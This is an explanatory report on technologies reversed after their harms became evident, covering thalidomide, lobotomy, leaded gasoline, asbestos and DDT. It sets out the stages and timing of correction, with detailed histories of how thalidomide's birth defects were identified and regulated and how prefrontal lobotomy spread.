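# Technologies adopted and later reversed after harms became evident

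## What a reversal is, and the five cases in outline

A technological reversal occurs when people withdraw or severely restrict a widely used technology because they have found that it does serious harm. Five well-documented examples are thalidomide (a sedative), prefrontal lobotomy (a brain operation), leaded gasoline, asbestos (a mineral) and DDT (an insecticide).

Each of the five met a real need, and competent people approved or praised it. Doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women because it relieved their nausea. Egas Moniz, the Portuguese neurologist who introduced lobotomy, received the Nobel Prize for it in 1949, and *The Legacy of Egas Moniz* attributes the operation's worldwide acceptance to the lack of any effective alternative for schizophrenia. DDT protected soldiers and civilians from malaria and typhus before it came into use on farms and in gardens. Very large numbers of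 people had been treated with or exposed to each of the five before its harms became evident.

### The five cases

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in the late 1950s as a non-addictive, non-barbiturate sedative, and doctors soon also prescribed it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and that it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. The main withdrawals came between November 1961 and the end of 1962.

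Prefrontal lobotomy was an operation meant to relieve severe mental illness by cutting nerve fibers that connect the front of the brain to deeper regions. Moniz introduced it in the 1930s, and the American doctors Walter Freeman and James Watts then popularized it. *From lobotomy to connectomics* (González, Rumià and colleagues, 2026) describes a phase of mass use, with up to 60,000 procedures, and a steep decline from the 1950s, when drugs such as the antipsychotic chlorpromazine arrived.

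Leaded gasoline contained tetraethyllead, a compound that refiners added from the early 1920s to make engines run better. Lead from exhaust contaminated air, soil, water and crops. It harmed children's developing brains and contributed to heart disease and stroke. By the 1970s almost all gasoline contained lead. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), high-income countries acted against leaded gasoline first, but 117 countries still used it in 2002, and the last sales, in Algeria, ended in July 2021.

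Asbestos is a group of strong, heat-resistant natural mineral fibers. From the second half of the nineteenth century onward, manufacturers put them into roof tiles, cement, brake pads and many other products. People who inhale the fibers can develop lung scarring, lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the linings of the chest and abdomen. The United Kingdom decided in 1998 to ban white asbestos, the last main type in use, and the European Union followed in 1999. More than 50 countries now prohibit asbestos, according to the World Health Organization's *Asbestos* (2024), while others still use it.

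American farmers and households widely adopted the synthetic insecticide DDT after 1945. It proved to persist in the environment, build up in fatty tissue and harm wildlife. In June 1972, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled nearly all uses, effective at the end of that year (EPA, *DDT Ban Takes Effect*, 1972). An international treaty, the Stockholm Convention, now restricts DDT worldwide but lets countries use it against disease-carrying insects where "no safer, effective, and affordable alternatives exist" (BRS Secretariat, *Collective Action against DDT*).

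### The stages of correction

Correction has six stages: use, first warning, established cause, decision, replacement and remaining damage.

This report dates a technology's use from when it became common, which may be long after its invention. Chemists first made DDT in 1874, but no one knew it killed insects until 1939, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975). DDT could not have caused large-scale harm before the 1940s, so its period of use is counted from then.

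The first warning is the earliest documented, reasoned statement by a competent observer that the technology does or will do the harm in question. Reports of nerve damage in some adults who took thalidomide were therefore a reason for suspicion, but not a first warning about birth defects. A clear candidate for asbestos is an 1898 report by the British factory inspector Lucy Deane, who described the "evil effects" of asbestos dust and the jagged, glass-like particles that a medical inspector had seen under the microscope. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of fourteen histories of hazards, opens with that report.

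A warning may be correct without convincing anyone. The cause is established when most independent specialists accept, based on published evidence, that the technology does the harm. Specialists are independent if their income doesn't depend on the product. Dating this point takes judgment, and careful historians may differ by several years, so any such date is approximate.

The decision is the act that stops or sharply limits use. A company may withdraw its product, a regulator may cancel a permit, or a legislature may pass a ban. Lobotomy fits this stage least well, because it declined mostly through many separate choices by doctors and hospitals. A formal decision does not always end the dispute. A 2024 EPA rule banned several uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos. Industry groups sued because they thought the rule went too far, and public health groups because they thought it did not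 go far enough. A US appeals court dismissed all the challenges on November 19, 2026. In the court's opinion, *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Engelhardt (2026) found that no challenger had standing, the legal right to bring the case, and did not rule on the merits of the ban.

Replacement depends on a substitute, another product or treatment that does enough of the same job to make withdrawal bearable. When the EPA cancelled DDT, it delayed the effective date by about six months so that farmers could switch, and it worked with the Department of Agriculture on a program to teach them to use other pesticides safely. Substitutes can also be hazardous. The WHO rates many of the fibers that can replace chrysotile as relatively low in hazard, but it found that some carry a high risk of cancer.

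Damage remains after a substitute has replaced the technology. Some of it is permanent injury. The rest comes from remaining exposure, which is contact with a harmful substance that persists in buildings, soil, food or bodies after sales have stopped. Asbestos in an old roof endangers the workers who demolish it decades later, and EPA's *DDT* reports that residues of concern persist in the United States from use that ended half a century ago. Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014), in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, call managing these leftovers "aftercare" and point out that the work of ending a technology may last longer than governing the technology itself.

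Two intervals measure the speed of this process. Detection lag is the time from the start of wide use until the cause is established, and action lag is the time from then until the first effective national restriction. If a product comes into wide use in 1950, specialists agree in 1962 that it causes a disease, and a government bans it in 1970, the detection lag is twelve years and the action lag is eight. The intervals only roughly separate the time taken to find out from the time taken to act, because a manufacturer that withholds its data or pays for reassuring studies lengthens the detection lag for commercial rather than scientific reasons.

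The stages need not come in order, and in the case of cholera, action came before proof. The London physician John Snow had argued since 1849 that contaminated water spread the disease. In September 1854, during an outbreak that killed about 500 people in ten days, he found that nearly all of the 83 people who had so far died in one neighborhood had drunk from the Broad Street pump. He recommended removing the pump's handle, and the authorities did so the next day. Most specialists still disagreed with Snow. The Royal College of Physicians had judged his theory "untenable," and the German bacteriologist Robert Koch announced his discovery of the responsible microbe only in 1884, so the action lag was negative. It helped that removing the handle would have done little harm if Snow was wrong, since cleaner piped water was available nearby. The European Environment Agency adds that the outbreak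 was already declining when the handle came off, so the pump is a better example of a sound decision under uncertainty than of a cure.

### Four terms for finding a cause

The disputes over these technologies make little sense without four ideas from epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed in populations and why. The explanations here are close to those in the *Glossary* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

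Latency is the time between a person's exposure and the appearance of the injury or disease. Sunburn appears within hours, so its cause is easy to identify. Cholera also appears quickly, but diseases caused by asbestos take decades. By the time the first workers fall ill, they may have changed jobs several times, and the product may have spread through a whole country. A long latency also means that people keep falling ill for many years after a ban.

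The background rate is how often an injury or disease occurs in people who were not exposed. In a large office, a few people have a headache on any given afternoon, so three headaches after a change of caterer don't show that the food was to blame. Suppose a new product causes 100 extra cases of some condition each year in a country. If the background is 5 cases a year, the total jumps to 105, and doctors will notice. If the background is 10,000, the total rises to 10,100, but chance alone moves a count of that size up or down by about 100 from year to year, so the extra cases can go unnoticed.

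A comparison group consists of similar people who did not have the exposure or treatment being studied. It provides an estimate of what would have happened anyway, which can reveal that a treatment is useless or harmful. For example, most people with a cold feel better within a week or so. Someone who takes a herbal remedy on the first day and recovers by the seventh may well credit the remedy, but only a comparison with similar people who took nothing can show whether it made any difference.

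Relative risk puts the comparison into a number:

relative risk = rate of injury among the exposed ÷ rate of injury among the unexposed

Relative risk is the rate of illness among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who were not. If 30 of the 100 wedding guests who ate the potato salad fall ill that night, and 3 of the 100 who did not eat it, the relative risk is 30% divided by 3%, or 10. A value of 1 would mean the salad made no difference. Epidemiologists also use the term loosely for several related ratios. A higher relative risk makes a harm easier to notice, but it is a poor guide to how many people are hurt. An exposure that raises the rate of a common disease by a tenth has a relative risk of only 1.1, which is easy to dispute. Yet if the whole population is exposed and the disease would otherwise strike 100,000 people a year, the exposure adds 10,000 cases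 annually.

### What does not count as a reversal

Most technologies that disappear do so without being found harmful. Typewriters, for example, became obsolete because computers were more useful. *Killing the coal*, a study of the exit from coal energy, distinguishes the passive "fading out" of a technology from actively phasing it out, and observes that technologies seldom vanish completely. Even an active phase-out may fall outside the definition of a reversal. Between 2009 and 2012, European Union regulation removed ordinary incandescent light bulbs from sale because they wasted energy, not because they had been found to injure users. Stegmaier and colleagues examine this case in detail.

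Obsolescence and reversal can overlap. American use of DDT fell from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, before the general ban. The EPA attributed the fall partly to insect resistance and better pesticides, and partly to public concern and earlier restrictions. Lobotomy is even harder to classify, because chlorpromazine gave doctors a replacement while criticism of the operation was growing. It belongs among the reversals because awareness of its harms contributed to its decline, but it is unclear how much that awareness contributed compared with the new drugs.

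A safety improvement keeps the technology and changes how people use it. Electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe mental illness by inducing a seizure with an electric current, dates from the same period of desperate psychiatric experimentation as lobotomy. Doctors added general anesthesia, muscle relaxants and better heart monitoring. González and colleagues describe the therapy as effective and still widely used.

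Refusing a technology before adoption prevents the harm instead of correcting it. Frances Kelsey, a physician at the US Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval of thalidomide despite pressure to grant it, because she was worried about reports of nerve damage and about possible effects in pregnancy. Dozens of other countries adopted the drug and later reversed that decision. *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation* (2026), a survey of how technologies end, has a separate category, "nonstart," for innovations that never launch.

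Finally, a reversal may apply to only some uses of a substance. Doctors today prescribe thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and for complications of leprosy, under programs that check that patients are not pregnant. This restriction is severe enough to count as a reversal. Although the drug helps patients, it can still do harm. Vargesson reports newly affected children in Brazil, where leprosy patients have shared their medicine with others.

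### The question

The way the five cases were selected limits what they can prove. All are what the European Environment Agency calls "false negatives," hazards that governments once regarded as harmless. They include no "false positives," in which a government restricted something that later proved safe, and no harms that have so far escaped notice. All five were also successfully corrected, so they cannot show how often correction fails. When the agency looked for false positives for its 2001 collection, it found none it considered suitable. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded gasoline and DDT to the histories. It also reexamined the question of false positives and concluded that they were few compared with false negatives. That conclusion deserves some caution, since many contributors to the two volumes had taken part in the disputes they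 described.

These cases can show how successful correction works. In each case, somebody had to notice a pattern, somebody had to prove its cause, and people with the power to stop the technology's use had to do so, within a few years in some cases and only after decades in others. What made that possible, and how long did each step take? Would the process still work if new technologies arrived much faster, as they might if AI takes over much of the inventing?

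## How an unexpected injury was noticed: thalidomide

Thalidomide had the shortest history of the five cases. Chemie Grünenthal launched it in West Germany in November 1957, under the name Contergan, and withdrew it four years later. During those years, doctors in several cities saw newborns with injuries that were almost unknown to them. They worked out, mostly by questioning the mothers, that the women had taken the drug during pregnancy.

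### What the company tested

Grünenthal's researchers published the results of their animal tests of thalidomide in 1956. Mice survived doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas 300 milligrams per kilogram of phenobarbitone, a common barbiturate, killed half of them. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also took smaller doses of thalidomide for 30 days without apparent harm. The researchers concluded that they had a sleeping pill with no risk of suicide by overdose, which would have been an advance on the barbiturates.

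Botting (2002), in *The History of Thalidomide*, points out that nobody measured how much of the drug reached the test animals' blood. Thalidomide dissolves poorly, so the animals may have absorbed very little of it. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British licensee, the Distillers Company, raised this possibility in print in 1960. He later tested a finely ground version in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal was selling for children, and found it highly toxic to mice. The first clinical report was also weak evidence, because it covered 300 patients but had no comparison group and did not state how long the treatment lasted.

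Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale. Grünenthal maintains that its testing met the standards of the time, and Vargesson treats whether it did as an open question. Botting's counterexample is meprobamate, a sedative first described in 1954. Its developer fed it to rats, mated them and examined the young. This shows that such tests were possible, but one example is not enough to show that they were routine.

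Whether tests on pregnant animals would have revealed thalidomide's harm depends on the species. Somers produced limb defects in rabbits within five months of the drug's withdrawal. Mice are less sensitive, so a company that tested only mice might have found nothing. Rat fetuses more often died and were reabsorbed than survived with deformities. Botting, who writes partly to defend animal experiments against their critics, has no doubt that the tests British authorities introduced in the early 1960s, which required rabbits as well as rodents, would have revealed the harm.

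Grünenthal advertised Contergan as completely harmless, and sales rose steeply through 1959. The company's leaflets had recommended the drug to pregnant women as early as 1956, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* (de Jesus, Santana and Leite, 2020). Morning sickness is most common early in pregnancy, so women who were prescribed thalidomide for it took the drug in the weeks when it could do the most damage.

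### An earlier signal: nerve damage

The first evidence that the drug caused harm came from adults. In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss asked Grünenthal whether Contergan could injure nerves, because three patients who had taken it for a year had developed polyneuritis, a disorder of many nerves at once. The company replied that it had heard of no such side effects, but doctors and pharmacists had been telling its representatives about cold hands and feet, tingling and dizziness since April.

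Voss presented the cases at a congress in April 1960. Another neurologist, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients. Grünenthal's representatives asked him to withdraw or delay it and he refused, but for unclear reasons it did not appear until May 1961. A British doctor, Leslie Florence, published first, in a letter about four patients in the *British Medical Journal* of December 31, 1960. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 known cases, and Grünenthal moved to have the drug sold only on prescription.

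These reports did not mention unborn children. The patients had typically taken the drug for months or years, whereas a single tablet can injure an embryo. But the reports contradicted the claim that thalidomide was harmless, and later helped arouse the suspicions of Kelsey in Washington, McBride in Sydney and a father whom Lenz interviewed in Germany.

### The first malformed children

The first affected child was born in December 1956, before thalidomide's launch, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had received sample tablets. The typical injury was phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing, so hands or feet grow close to the trunk.

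In 1959 a Munich gynecologist, Weidenbach, described one such child. He found no similar case in the German literature or in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children, which went back to 1913. In September 1960 the doctors Kosenow and Pfeiffer presented two children from the same small town, born one day apart. Investigators established only years later that all three mothers had taken thalidomide. The mother of the child Weidenbach described had taken it in Grippex, a flu remedy that contained several other drugs.

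By 1961 the increase was obvious. The pediatrician Wiedemann reported that a clinic in Krefeld had seen 13 cases in ten months, compared with only four between 1950 and 1959. He ruled out infection, radiation, contraceptive chemicals and attempted abortion, and concluded that some newly introduced poison was responsible.

Another pediatrician, Weicker, nearly identified the cause in August. Five of the 20 mothers in his series mentioned Contergan. He dropped the idea because the United States had no such epidemic, and someone had wrongly told him that Americans used the drug widely.

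### McBride in Sydney

William McBride was an obstetrician at Crown Street Women's Hospital in Sydney, which handled about 4,000 births a year. On May 4, 1961, he delivered a baby with severely malformed arms and a blocked bowel. He delivered a similar baby on May 24 and a third on June 8. All three died. In seven years of practice McBride had never seen such injuries.

The hospital's superintendent, John Newlinds, already knew that its malformation rate was three times the national average. He and his wife had marked the mothers' addresses with pins on a wall map, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an excerpt from Jennifer Vanderbes's book *Wonder Drug*. Some of the pins clustered around a nuclear reactor south of the city, and the couple kept the map secret to avoid a panic.

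McBride also considered the reactor and a shared illness. Then he saw from the patients' cards that all three women had had nausea and that he had given each of them Distaval, the local brand of thalidomide. He had praised the drug in a letter to Distillers a month earlier. The company's 20-page bulletin did not indicate that anyone had tested it in pregnancy. It did mention that thalidomide derives from glutamic acid, as does aminopterin, a cancer drug that doctors knew could cause abortion. McBride also remembered Florence's letter about nerve damage.

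McBride had prescribed the drug freely and delivered the babies himself, so he could link a prescription to a birth eight months later by looking through his own records.

The hospital stopped using thalidomide in June 1961, but McBride could not persuade many others. Distillers' local sales manager thought it preposterous that such an effect could have gone unnoticed in Britain for years. A professor of pharmacology declined to pay for an animal study. The warning reached Distillers in London only on November 21, and *The Lancet* published McBride's letter on December 16, after the German withdrawal.

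McBride's letter reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with congenital abnormalities in about 1.5% of babies in general. Those figures give a relative risk of about 13. The estimate is rough because McBride did not state how many women he had treated. It is probably also too low, because he counted only multiple severe defects among the exposed babies but defects of every kind among babies in general.

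McBride's later career is a reason not to rely on one observer's judgment. In 1981 he tried to show that another pregnancy drug, Debendox, had similar effects. UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016) notes that his attempt led to a case over his falsification of data, and that later research found no link between Debendox and birth defects.

### Lenz and the events of November 1961

Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, spent much of 1961 visiting affected families, often with Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of one of the children. Lenz estimated that severe limb defects had become ten times as common in Hamburg and perhaps a hundred times as common in some towns farther west. He was sure that the defects had a single cause. But when he asked one family about new drugs, the ten they listed did not include Contergan.

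Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* dates the turning point to the weekend of November 11 and 12. On the first day, a mother mentioned Contergan. On the second, a father told Lenz he suspected the drug because he had read that the tablets damaged nerves. In the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke also traces the clue to nerve damage, but in his version one mother had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking the drug.

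In Lenz's first questionnaires, about 20% of mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked all the parents about the drug by name, half reported it, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Schulte-Hillen's wife at first could not remember taking it, but then recalled one or two tablets on the evening of her father's funeral, when she was a month pregnant.

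Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on November 15 and wrote to the company the next day. He argued that it should stop selling the drug until someone had shown it to be safe, instead of waiting for proof of harm. On November 18 he told a pediatricians' conference in Düsseldorf that he suspected a substance, which he did not name. He warned that every month of delay would mean dozens more injured children. Of the 46 mothers in his series, 41 had taken a thalidomide product in early pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press.

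Company representatives met Lenz on November 20, 21 and 24. They demanded his files, warned of legal consequences if his accusations were false, and refused to promise not to use his material in a lawsuit against him. At the last meeting, which regional health officials attended, the representatives agreed only to a label warning against use in pregnancy. After the representatives left, the officials decided to have local health departments stop the sale. On November 26 the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published the story, and within hours Grünenthal announced the withdrawal. It told the federal medical association that press reports had "undermined the basis of scientific discussion."

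Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno (2022) observe in *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* that historians disagree about whether Lenz's warning or the newspaper caused the withdrawal. The sequence suggests that both were necessary. Grünenthal resisted Lenz's evidence for more than a week and gave way on the day it became public, but the newspaper would have had no story without Lenz.

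### From suspicion to proof

After the withdrawal, some specialists still doubted that thalidomide had caused the birth defects. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, perhaps the leading authority on the causes of birth defects, pointed out that some mothers had taken the drug and had healthy children, while others had affected children and denied taking it.

The first objection was that some women who took thalidomide had unharmed babies. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, placed the critical phase between the 27th and 40th days after conception, so taking the drug only after that period could leave a baby unharmed. The second objection was that some mothers of injured babies were not known to have taken the drug. But some women forgot having taken a single tablet, and some remedies contained thalidomide without naming it. The drug was also sold under many brand names, eight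 of which Lenz listed in a January 1962 letter to *The Lancet*, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*.

Parents who hear that a drug is suspected may also falsely "remember" its use. Edelgard Nowack addressed this risk in a 1965 study, which Newman (2014) translated in *English translations of 3 early German papers*. From 945 cases, she selected 82 with precise dates of intake supported by prescriptions, medical records or statements. Even hospital records were imperfect. One listed two tablets for a woman who recalled taking one almost every night.

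The type of injury varied with when the mother took thalidomide, in an orderly sequence that was unlikely to be a coincidence. Counting from the mother's last period, exposure between days 34 and 38 was linked to missing ears, between days 38 and 43 to missing arms, and between days 46 and 50 to thumbs with an extra joint. Nearly all the injuries followed exposure between days 34 and 50.

Populations without the drug served as comparison groups. West Germany had thousands of affected children and East Germany had none. Helen Taussig, an American cardiologist who investigated in Europe in early 1962, learned that the children of US servicemen there seemed unaffected and that US Army hospitals did not use thalidomide. Cases appeared more frequent among the children of Grünenthal's employees. In Hamburg, 0.17% of newborns had the new defects, but Lenz and Knapp found no increase in other malformations.

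Finally, affected births tracked thalidomide sales, rising each year from 1959 as the drug became popular. Babies are born about eight months after the sensitive weeks, so if thalidomide was the cause, the German epidemic should have ended around the end of July 1962. Lenz's monthly counts show a rapid fall after the withdrawal. Warkany later called the epidemic's disappearance "the real proof."

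By the summer of 1962, most specialists had good reason to accept thalidomide as the cause, so the detection lag was about four and a half years from the launch, or about three from the sales boom of 1959. Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug several months before Warkany's doubts were settled, so the action lag was slightly negative, as it had been with the Broad Street pump.

### Why it took four years

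Once doctors began to look, the cause of the injury was unusually easy to find. The injury was visible at birth and so rare that a few cases in one hospital were alarming. It appeared within months of exposure, so many mothers could still work out what they had taken and when. Vandenbroucke attributes the discovery chiefly to how striking the defect was and how strongly it was linked to the drug.

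The same features did not help much while cases were few and scattered. Sales became large only in 1959, and the affected children were born most of a year later. Each doctor saw one or two of them and had no reason to think colleagues elsewhere were seeing the same thing. Distillers' managing director complained in early 1962 that a lack of official statistics made the drug's effects hard to establish. Thalidomide also looked harmless because many women who took it while pregnant had healthy babies.

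The belief that thalidomide was harmless made the injury harder to notice, because it discouraged patients from mentioning the drug and doctors from asking about it. This belief mattered more than another common explanation, that scientists did not yet know drugs could cross the placenta and reach the fetus. Doctors already knew that penicillin and morphine did so.

### The number of children and the cost of delay

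The usual total of more than 10,000 affected children is an estimate. Taussig gave a lower figure in the spring of 1962, up to 6,000 in Germany and more than 1,000 elsewhere, but some exposed women had not yet given birth. As many as 40% of severely affected babies died in infancy, and the drug also caused an unknown number of miscarriages. Spain kept no official register, and estimates there range from 1,500 to 3,000 affected births.

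The drug disappeared from different countries at different times.

| Place | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Crown Street Women's Hospital, Sydney | Hospital stopped using it | June 1961 |
| West Germany | Grünenthal withdrew it | Late November 1961 |
| United Kingdom | Distillers withdrew it | Around the start of December 1961 |
| Canada | Merrell withdrew it at the government's request | March 1962 |
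| Brazil | Sales stopped | 1962 |
| Spain | Government prohibited it | Order in May 1962, official ban in January 1963 |

Canada had allowed prescription sales only since April 1961, so more than a quarter of the legal sales period came after the German withdrawal. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada* reports that some pharmacies still had the drug in mid-May 1962 and that more than 100 Canadian children were affected. It is unknown how many of them a prompt withdrawal would have spared, partly because the company sent some doctors a warning in December. Spanish authorities denied for more than 30 years that the drug had been sold in Spain, which kept survivors from being recognized and compensated.

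Tablets already in people's homes remained dangerous after the drug was withdrawn. One German doctor had urged that it "must disappear out of the last drawer in every house." Sherri Chessen, an American television presenter, took Distaval that her husband had brought back from England. She became pregnant in May 1962, months after the British withdrawal, and learned only in July that the pills were thalidomide. She had to travel to Sweden for an abortion.

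### Why Kelsey refused approval

The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, under the name Kevadon, on September 12, 1960. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling the drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, found the application deficient and rejected several revised versions too.

Kelsey's first objections concerned the quality of the evidence. Many of the clinical reports were "more testimonial than scientific," according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*, and her colleagues found discrepancies between the German studies and their English translations. They also doubted that the body absorbed the drug as the company described. Kelsey's husband, a pharmacologist, was struck by the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose. He wrote that this could not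 be said of any other substance, in comments quoted in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

In February 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that nerve damage "did not seem the sort of side effect" she would expect from a simple sleeping pill. The letter also led her to ask about pregnancy. If a few months' use could injure an adult's nerves, a fetus might be exposed for even longer. During the Second World War she had studied quinine in rabbits and learned that the drug crossed the placenta and that fetuses, unlike adults, could not break it down.

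Merrell's evidence covered only late pregnancy. Merrell's director of clinical research had written one of the supporting papers, which was published under the name of the Cincinnati obstetrician Ray Nulsen. Nulsen later testified that he had passed on his results by telephone, or perhaps over lunch or golf. In a memo dated September 26, 1961, Kelsey was still expressing concern about "the possible effect on a fetus" (quoted in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster*, 2019).

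Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve thalidomide because the company had not shown that it was safe, and she considered it the agency's job to insist on that evidence. Neither she nor anyone else in Washington had yet heard about the malformed children in Europe, but requiring proof of safety still protected people from that injury.

The protection had a large gap, because companies needed no permission to hand out unapproved drugs for "trials." Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having affected children, according to Tantibanchachai. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that after the German withdrawal, Merrell wrote to just 37 of the doctors. The FDA knew about only these 37, because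 Merrell had named no others in its application.

### The 1962 drug law

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a drug reform bill. American magazines and *The New York Times* had covered thalidomide in early 1962, but the stories drew little attention. In July, Kefauver's side took Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. Congress then passed the bill, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10.

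The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and ended automatic approval. Companies also had to give the FDA a plan before testing a drug on people, and their investigators had to keep records of who received it. The FDA gained 180 days to review an application and control over prescription drug advertising, and it had to reexamine the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938.

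The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, but the controls on trials addressed what had gone wrong in the United States. Critics argued that the law made drugs more expensive and slowed their development. Approvals of new drug substances fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the following decade. These figures do not distinguish useful drugs that patients lost from ineffective ones they were better off without.

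### The controlled return

Thalidomide returned to medical use through an accidental discovery. In 1965 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Israel, reported that he had given it as a sedative to a patient with a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy, and that the patient's skin lesions cleared within three days. The FDA approved thalidomide for this complication in 1998 and for multiple myeloma in 2006.

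The 1998 approval came with a program called STEPS, which registered both doctors and patients. Women who could become pregnant had to test negative for pregnancy before treatment, use two forms of contraception and be retested every month. The program later became a model for controlling isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects.

Controlling thalidomide depends on knowing who has the tablets. Brazil, which has many more leprosy patients than the United States, has used the drug for leprosy since 1965. Doctors there identified new cases of thalidomide injury from the 1970s onward. A 2003 law and detailed rules in 2011 tightened control, but de Jesus and colleagues found that some health centers had dispensed the drug without the required accreditation and that the health ministry still had no national patient register. The ministry bought almost 104 million tablets between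 1998 and 2018, about 70% of them for leprosy.

The continuing harm is much harder to measure than the original epidemic. In *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues (2011) found that the rate of thalidomide-type limb defects in Brazil rose from 1.92 per 10,000 births in 1982–1999 to 3.10 in 2000–2008, when the drug was more widely available. The rate did not increase in the south, where leprosy is less common.

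But other conditions cause similar defects, and specialist hospitals attract difficult pregnancies. When the researchers excluded those hospitals, the increase was no longer statistically clear. When they looked more closely at 96 newborns with limb defects in 2007 and 2008, they found two whose injuries suggested thalidomide. Both mothers denied taking it, as had the mothers in three earlier Brazilian cases with characteristic injuries.

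## How a treatment was judged without controls: prefrontal lobotomy

The harms of lobotomy were easier to trace than those of thalidomide, where doctors had to connect an injury with a tablet taken months earlier. The damage followed directly from the surgeon's cut, and doctors who used the operation described it in their own papers. They disagreed about whether the patients were better off overall. To answer that, they needed to know how similar patients fared without surgery, and few of them tried to find out until the operation was already common.

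### What the operation cut, and why

In the standard operation, known in Europe as leucotomy, the surgeon drilled a hole in each side of the skull, inserted a narrow instrument and swept it through the white matter, or nerve fibers, of the frontal lobes. The surgeon could not see what the instrument was cutting. In *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy*, a thesis from the late 1950s, the British psychiatrist Robin explains that the cut also damaged small blood vessels and led to degeneration deeper in the brain. The injury was permanent. *Localized cortical chronic traumatic encephalopathy pathology after single, severe axonal injury* describes five patients who died at an average age of 78 and still had severe white-matter damage where the surgeon had cut.

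Egas Moniz thought that in healthy people the connections between brain cells change easily, so ideas come and go. In mental patients, he believed, some connections had become fixed, and a few ideas crowded out all others. He concluded that to cure the patient, a surgeon had to destroy the fixed connections, especially in the frontal lobes.

Moniz relied more on patients with brain injuries and tumors than on animal research when he developed his operation. He is usually said to have got the idea in London in 1935, from a lecture about a chimpanzee that became docile after frontal lobe surgery. Robin points out that Moniz gave this lecture less than half a page in his monograph and thought animals could teach doctors little about mental illness. Since surgeons had reached the frontal lobes before without much inconvenience to their patients, he reasoned that his operation would do no harm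 even if it failed. By 1937 he was arguing that the treatment rested on its results and not on any theory.

### Moniz's first twenty patients

Moniz's results came from 20 patients who had the operation between mid-November 1935 and the end of January 1936. Gout had crippled his hands, so his colleague Pedro Almeida Lima operated under his direction. Lima injected alcohol into the brains of the first seven patients to destroy tissue, then switched to a cutting instrument, the leucotome. Moniz reported that seven patients recovered, seven improved and six did not change. He had followed the earliest patients for up to three months and the later ones for only one.

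Moniz judged his own invention soon after surgery and without a comparison group. He was a neurologist, and the patients came to him from other doctors' wards. When some were apathetic after the operation, he suggested that they might have been apathetic already, since they "were not very well known before." In a 1937 paper he called the procedure "always safe" and reported no adverse events, according to *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery*.

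Moniz's colleague Sobral Cid, the professor of psychiatry at Lisbon, referred four of the 20 patients but soon disapproved and refused to cooperate further, according to a 1986 article in The New York Review of Books. The article discusses *Great and Desperate Cures*, a history of the operation by the psychologist Elliot Valenstein, who found Moniz's accounts of the seven "recovered" patients wholly inadequate.

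### Freeman, Watts and the spread of the operation

Walter Freeman, a neurologist in Washington, read Moniz's reports in 1936 and ordered two leucotomes from Paris. On September 14, he and the neurosurgeon James Watts operated on their first patient, a woman with depression named Alice Hammatt. Six days later she was agitated and disoriented and had difficulty with language (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025, *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery*). Freeman and Watts were still pleased with the result and published it immediately. By the end of the year they had operated on 20 people.

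In January 1946 Freeman began using a faster method, transorbital lobotomy, which he adapted from the Italian psychiatrist Fiamberti. He made the patient unconscious with electric shocks, drove an ice pick through the thin bone above the eyeball and swung it from side to side. The procedure took less than ten minutes and required neither a surgeon nor an operating room. Watts found it repugnant, and their partnership ended. In West Virginia, 228 state hospital patients underwent the procedure within 12 days in 1952.

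Freeman also lowered the threshold for operating. In 1938 he and Watts wanted patients who had been ill long enough to have a poor outlook and had not responded to any recognized treatment. By 1957 he recommended surgery for people whose progress was still unsatisfactory in the second half of their first year of illness. El-Hai writes in *Lessons of the First Era of Psychosurgery* that Freeman had 3,400 patients, who came to include children.

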